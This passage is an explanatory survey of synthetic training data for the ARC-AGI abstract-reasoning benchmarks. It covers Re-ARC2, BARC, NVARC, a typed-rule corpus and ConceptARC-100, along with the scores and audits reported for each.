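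To repeat the experiment on ARC-AGI-2, Zhao and colleagues needed examples for its 1,000 training tasks. RE-ARC already covered the 391 that also belong to the ARC-AGI-1 training set. For the other 609, they used a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and called the result Re-ARC2.

The agent studied each task, inferred the rule and wrote a verifier and a generator in Hodel's DSL. The verifier had to reproduce every official pair. The generator normally had to produce 1,000 different pairs that passed the verifier, each with an output different from its input. The agent also compared pictures of the new pairs with the originals and revised the programs until every check succeeded.

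People who reviewed the results found 19 tasks that needed correcting, but only two had the wrong rule. Most of the others had problems such as too little variety or an unsuitable range of colours.

A second model, Claude Opus 5, then worked out each rule from scratch and compared it with the programs. It flagged 22 of the 609 tasks. On review, seven had faults in the generated data, nine had errors in the official examples and six were false alarms. The same audit flagged 27 of the 400 tasks in the original RE-ARC. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of those 27 had real faults, but the result suggests the agent's programs were about as reliable as Hodel's handwritten ones.

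The table shows CHARM's average pass@2 over three or four training runs, except for the 28.5%, which comes from a single run.

| Test set | Generated examples in training | Full table | Compact table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | None | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | RE-ARC | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | None | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | RE-ARC | Not reported | 28.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Re-ARC2 | 28.2% | 37.2% |

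The original RE-ARC accounts for about half of the compact model's gain on ARC-AGI-2, and the rest came with Re-ARC2, which covers about 600 more rules. After longer training, CHARM reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial models score far higher, but CHARM learned from grid tasks alone, and its ARC-AGI-1 version has only about 44 million parameters.

All of these scores are for public evaluation tasks whose demonstration pairs, but not test outputs, were in CHARM's training data. CHARM needs those pairs because it must learn a list of numbers for each task before attempting it. Zhao and colleagues also tested models trained on ARC-AGI-1 on 114 new evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-2, none of which the models solved at first. The compact version reached 12% after learning lists for the new tasks from their demonstration pairs, with the rest of the network frozen.

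CHARM's scores therefore don't measure how well a finished model handles tasks it has never seen. The comparison between training with and without RE-ARC is still fair, because the models trained without it had the same demonstration pairs. Seeing those pairs very often didn't help CHARM either. In single runs on ARC-AGI-1 with RE-ARC, it scored 79.5% with two copies of each evaluation pair in the training data and 55.4% with 100 copies.

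Liu and colleagues added the intermediate steps between input and output to existing RE-ARC examples. They used GPT-5.5 to break the task programs into single actions and obtained intermediate grids for 270,854 of the 400,000 released pairs. Training a small vision model to follow these steps raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 63.9% to 65.5%. That gain depended on extra components that kept the demonstration pairs and the objects available to the model at every step. Without them, the intermediate grids lowered the score from 62.3% to 61.6%.

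## BARC: new tasks written by language models from hand-made programs

BARC adds new rules, whereas RE-ARC can produce any number of examples but only for 400 known rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, 2024) wrote programs for 160 of the public training tasks and had language models recombine them into hundreds of thousands of new tasks. They then trained solvers, also called BARC, on these tasks.

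### What a seed contains

Each handwritten program, or seed, covers one training task and has three parts. A plain-English comment, inspired by LARC, describes the grids and the rule. One Python function turns an input grid into its output grid, and another makes random input grids.

In task 1b2d62fb, for example, the input has two patterns of maroon cells separated by a blue column. An output cell is teal if the same position is empty in both patterns. The seed's rule function finds the blue column, splits the grid there and compares the two halves. Its input function picks a height and width from 2 to 9, fills two grids of that size with random maroon and black cells, and joins them with a blue column.

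Every task needs its own input function because a good input for one rule is usually useless for another. For example, a random grid without a blue bar wouldn't illustrate this rule. Li and colleagues also doubted that a language model could draw such precise grids directly, so they had it write code that draws them.

The seeds share a library of common operations, such as finding connected shapes, detecting symmetry and placing a shape in a free spot. A seed can also use any other Python code, so the library doesn't limit what programs can do the way a DSL does.

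### From 160 seeds to 400,000 tasks

The pipeline makes a new task in three steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of seed descriptions and invents new ones in a similar style.
2. A search finds the seeds whose descriptions are most like the new one. A language model uses them as examples and writes the rule function and input function for the new task.
3. The computer runs the input function to make input grids, then runs the rule function on them to get the outputs.

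A filter discards tasks whose programs crash, yield fewer than four pairs or give different outputs on different runs. It also discards tasks with grids larger than 30 by 30 or where the output always matches the input. Another check changes which number stands for which colour and rejects programs whose results no longer agree. This catches programs that do arithmetic on the colour numbers, which would make no sense to someone looking at coloured squares.

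Coding mistakes do less harm in BARC than in RE-ARC, which has to reproduce existing rules. If the code for a new task doesn't match its description, the pairs still follow a consistent rule, because the code defines it. But the filter doesn't test whether anyone could infer that rule from the pairs, or whether two programs implement the same rule.

Li and colleagues built two datasets this way. ARC-Heavy has 200,000 tasks generated from 160 seeds. They wrote the last 60 seeds for training tasks that were still difficult for their earlier models. ARC-Potpourri, with 400,000 tasks, combines ARC-Heavy with the synthetic tasks from their earlier experiments. It also includes 100,000 RE-ARC examples, which they used only for transduction.

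### Training for induction and transduction

Because every BARC task comes with both a program and grids, the same tasks can train an inductive solver and a transductive one. Li and colleagues trained one of each, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. The training minimised these two losses:

Transduction loss = E[−log t_θ(*y*_test | *x*_train, *y*_train, *x*_test)]

Induction loss = E[−log i_θ(*f* | *x*_train, *y*_train, *x*_test)]

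Here *x*_train and *y*_train are the demonstration inputs and outputs, *x*_test is the test input, *y*_test is its correct output and *f* is the program for the rule. t_θ is the probability that the transduction model assigns to the correct grid, and i_θ is the probability that the induction model assigns to the correct program. θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and E is an average over the training tasks. The negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, so minimizing it trains each model to make the correct answer more likely.

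To solve a new task, the induction model writes thousands of candidate programs and discards any that fail to reproduce the demonstration outputs. Let *F* be the collection of grids that the remaining programs produce from the test input. The ensemble, which combines the two models, chooses its answer *ŷ* as follows:

*ŷ* ~ Uniform(*F*), if *F* is not empty

*ŷ* = arg max_*y* t_θ(*y* | *x*_train, *y*_train, *x*_test), if *F* is empty

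The solver picks at random from the answers of programs that fit the demonstration pairs. If no program fits, it uses the transduction model's most likely grid. Programs take priority because the solver can check them against the pairs, whereas it can't check a direct prediction. About 9% of the programs that fitted the pairs still gave the wrong test output, so the larger systems took a majority vote among the fitting programs.

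### The 2024 results

The table shows the percentage of public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks that each system solved within two attempts. The systems in the last two rows also used test-time training for transduction and more candidate programs for induction.

| Training data | Induction | Transduction | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tasks, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
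| 100,000 tasks, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| ARC-Heavy | 30.50% | 29.75% | 43.25% |
| ARC-Potpourri | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

In the early experiments, induction mostly solved tasks that transduction failed, and vice versa. Two neural networks can solve different tasks by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each model from different random starting points. Copies that used the same method tended to solve the same tasks, but copies that used different methods did not. Induction was better at counting and at combining several operations, while transduction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

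The overlap may have been greater in the final systems. Induction solved 38% of the tasks and transduction 43%, which add up to 81%, but the ensemble solved 56.75%. The two methods may therefore have overlapped on as many as 24% of the tasks.

Writing more seeds soon stopped helping, but generating more tasks from the same seeds kept improving the scores. Li and colleagues suspected that each seed introduces a few basic concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all of them. The induction model still did much better on the tasks the seeds came from. In *Iteration 21 fix bug with data*, a developer writing as ironbar sampled several hundred programs per task. At least one was right for 61% of the training tasks but only about 22% of the evaluation tasks. Part of that gap arises because the evaluation tasks are harder.

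The best ensemble came close to the average person's score of 60.2% on the same tasks. BARC's models did better than people on the fifth of tasks that people found hardest, and worse on the fifth they found easiest.

The full system needed too much compute to run on the private test set. A reduced version had no test-time training and sampled fewer than 400 programs per task, compared with 20,000 in the full system. It scored 19% on the private tasks and 36.5% on the public ones, so the reduction in compute explains only part of the drop from the full system's 56.75%. The cuts affected induction most, and it solved just 4% of the private tasks alone.

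### Does training on 400,000 tasks defeat the purpose of ARC?

Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for, but training on 400,000 similar tasks looks like large-scale preparation. Li and colleagues raised this objection themselves and replied that the real training data are the 160 hand-made seeds. They compared the other tasks to dreams, in which a system practises on material it invents from what it already knows. On this view, BARC needs few examples but a lot of computing.

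This reply leaves out what the language models contribute. The task sets in the first two rows of the table are the same size and both came from 100 seeds, but GPT-4's descriptions raised the induction score from 11% to 19%. That improvement must have come from GPT-4, which learned from far more than 160 examples. A seed also contains much more information than an ordinary ARC task, since it includes an explanation, a working program and a way to generate unlimited new pairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on knowledge people put into the seeds, and that it doesn't become more capable by solving tasks.

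The evaluation tasks were new to BARC, so its scores are evidence that it can handle unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence that it learns efficiently, because they also reflect all its earlier training.

### How many of the seeds are wrong?

Moffitt compared the BARC seeds with RE-ARC and ARC-GEN by running programs from one project on examples from another. ARC-GEN has no separate programs for solving tasks, so it supplied only examples. The table shows the number of tasks on which the programs gave the expected outputs.

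| Programs | BARC seed examples | RE-ARC examples | ARC-GEN examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC rule functions | 108 of 108 | 4 of 108 (3.7%) | 108 of 108 |
| RE-ARC verifiers | 65 of 400 (16.25%) | 400 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

The comparison covers 108 tasks with BARC seeds, which is 27% of the training set. Li and colleagues describe 160 seeds, or 40%, so the comparison leaves out about a third of them.

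All 108 programs passed on ARC-GEN's examples, so the 3.7% does not measure how many BARC programs are faulty. They fail on RE-ARC's examples mainly because Hodel widened the rules. *PotARCin* describes task a85d4709, where every original grid is 3 by 3 and the position of a grey cell in each row determines the row's colour. RE-ARC allows wider grids and divides them into three regions. A program written for three columns can be correct for the original task and still fail on these wider grids.

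The 16.25% is misleadingly low, because RE-ARC's verifiers could pass on at most the 108 tasks for which BARC had examples. They passed on 65 of these and failed on 43 (40%). According to Moffitt, nearly a third of BARC's tasks are incorrect. The 43 failures most likely come from BARC's input functions, which may make grids that don't suit the task, since its rule functions passed on ARC-GEN's examples. RE-ARC's wider rules are a less likely cause, because a wider rule should still work on ordinary grids.

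Some of the 43 may not be faulty, because a BARC seed can generalize a task differently than RE-ARC does, and a few of RE-ARC's verifiers fail even on an original example. Faulty seeds are a bigger problem for testing solutions to the original tasks than for training, because even a grid that the original task would never contain gets an output that follows the seed's rule.

### NVARC: more synthetic tasks, but no programs at test time

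The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition generated tasks on a similar scale. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The runner-up scored 16.53%.

Contest entries had to run within a tight time limit, which ruled out long chains of reasoning. NVIDIA explains that the team did the computationally heavy reasoning beforehand by having large language models create puzzles in stages. It then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on these puzzles. The model works by transduction and relies on test-time training, so NVARC kept BARC's approach to data but not its program-writing solver.

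The NVARC team released 103,000 synthetic puzzles. Its training data also included RE-ARC, Mini-ARC and ConceptARC, a set of handmade tasks. Augmentation expanded the combined data to 3.26 million samples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) puts the synthetic share at about 90%. NVARC's win doesn't show how much the new puzzles helped, because the team also improved the ARChitects' test-time training method, which had won the previous year.

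### A corpus of 12,000 typed rules

In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh tried to fix two weaknesses they saw in BARC and NVARC. Neither project reported checking that different programs implement different rules, or that a task's pairs are enough to identify its rule. Nguyen and Trinh's corpus has 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. They chose the rules by systematic search, without a language model. The rules are programs in a typed language, in which each operation accepts and returns only certain kinds of data. One rule takes the three topmost objects, lines up their upper-right corners and keeps only the cells that all three cover.

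Nguyen and Trinh checked that each rule was new by running it on a fixed set of test grids and comparing its results with those of the rules already in the corpus. The 89,600 candidate programs in the main search all had different code, but they rejected 35,128 as duplicates, most of them only after allowing for rotations and reflections. Because programs with different code can apply the same rule, BARC's count of 400,000 tasks may also overstate its number of different rules.

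Each task has five demonstration pairs and one test pair. A task enters the corpus only if similar rules, including every version of the program with one element changed, fail on at least two of the six pairs. Twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying the input or cropping it, must also fail. These checks rule out only some alternative rules, and nobody tested whether people could solve the tasks.

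Nguyen and Trinh then trained NVARC's released model further on the corpus and tested it on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The table shows the main results, with scores out of 100.

| Further training | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96 |
| 1,920 real tasks | 22 | 31.72 |
| 1,920 real tasks and all 95,993 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.61 |

The real tasks came from the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 sets, which overlap, so the 1,920 records cover 1,147 different tasks. Besides the typed-rule corpus, Nguyen and Trinh tried several other collections of synthetic tasks. The six checkpoints (saved versions of the model) trained with synthetic tasks scored between 26.53 and 29.31 when run alone, below the 31.72 average. Running one of these checkpoints alongside the model trained on real tasks didn't raise the average either.

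Scores from repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and each of these six scores comes from a single run. The differences among them therefore mean little, and several are too close to 28.96 to show that the synthetic tasks lowered the score. But all six were at least 2.4 points below the real-task average, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Synthetic tasks may still be useful despite this result, because the starting model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples and may have had little left to gain from more. The model in the last row of the table also had much less practice on real tasks, which made up only 2% of its training mixture.

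The corpus also looks quite different from ARC. No output is larger than its input, and the two have the same shape in 10.2% of pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. The inputs are about twice as large, always contain six colours and include a strip of cells that identifies the role of each colour.

Grid size is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment, Nguyen and Trinh trained on 36,000 tasks generated by only 72 programs. The test inputs covered every size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 almost equally. The model improved on new tasks from the same programs, with accuracy rising from 5.8% to 61.7%, but not on real ARC evaluation tasks, where it went from solving 9 of 47 test inputs to solving 8.

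### ConceptARC and ConceptARC-100

ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, has ten handmade tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, counting, and copying. The tasks for one concept have different rules, so a solver that has grasped the concept should do well on most of them. Researchers now also train models on ConceptARC. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists three small networks, HRM, TRM and SE-RRM, whose training data includes the 160 ConceptARC tasks.

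In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues introduced a generator for the same 16 concepts and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks per concept. The generator builds each task from a layout, a selector and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells scattered inside and around it, with a selector that picks the red cells inside and an action that turns them green. Changing the selector to pick objects above another object gives a task about above and below. Each concept limits which layouts, selectors and actions can be combined.

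People reviewed all 1,600 tasks and found that 6.2% had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstration pairs. The researchers then corrected those tasks. A person who hadn't seen the labels identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the tasks.

Each task has three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs, so a lucky answer counts for less than in ARC. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test inputs right on average. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and on judging whether things are the same or different (36%). It solved at least one test input in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%.

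Ambiguous tasks probably don't account for most of these failures, because for 69% of the tasks, every one of the ten test inputs was solved by at least one of the models. Qwen3.5-27B evidently mastered some rules and applied others correctly only on certain grids, rather than guessing afresh each time. If each answer had an independent 63% chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten inputs for only about 1% of the tasks.

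Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a vision model with 18 million parameters, from scratch on the demonstration pairs. With three pairs per task, it got 17.59% of the test inputs right and solved all ten test inputs for 2% of the tasks. When they used the generator to increase this to 24 pairs per task, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten for 58.3% of the tasks. That is better than any of the language models did, but the language models saw only three pairs per task.
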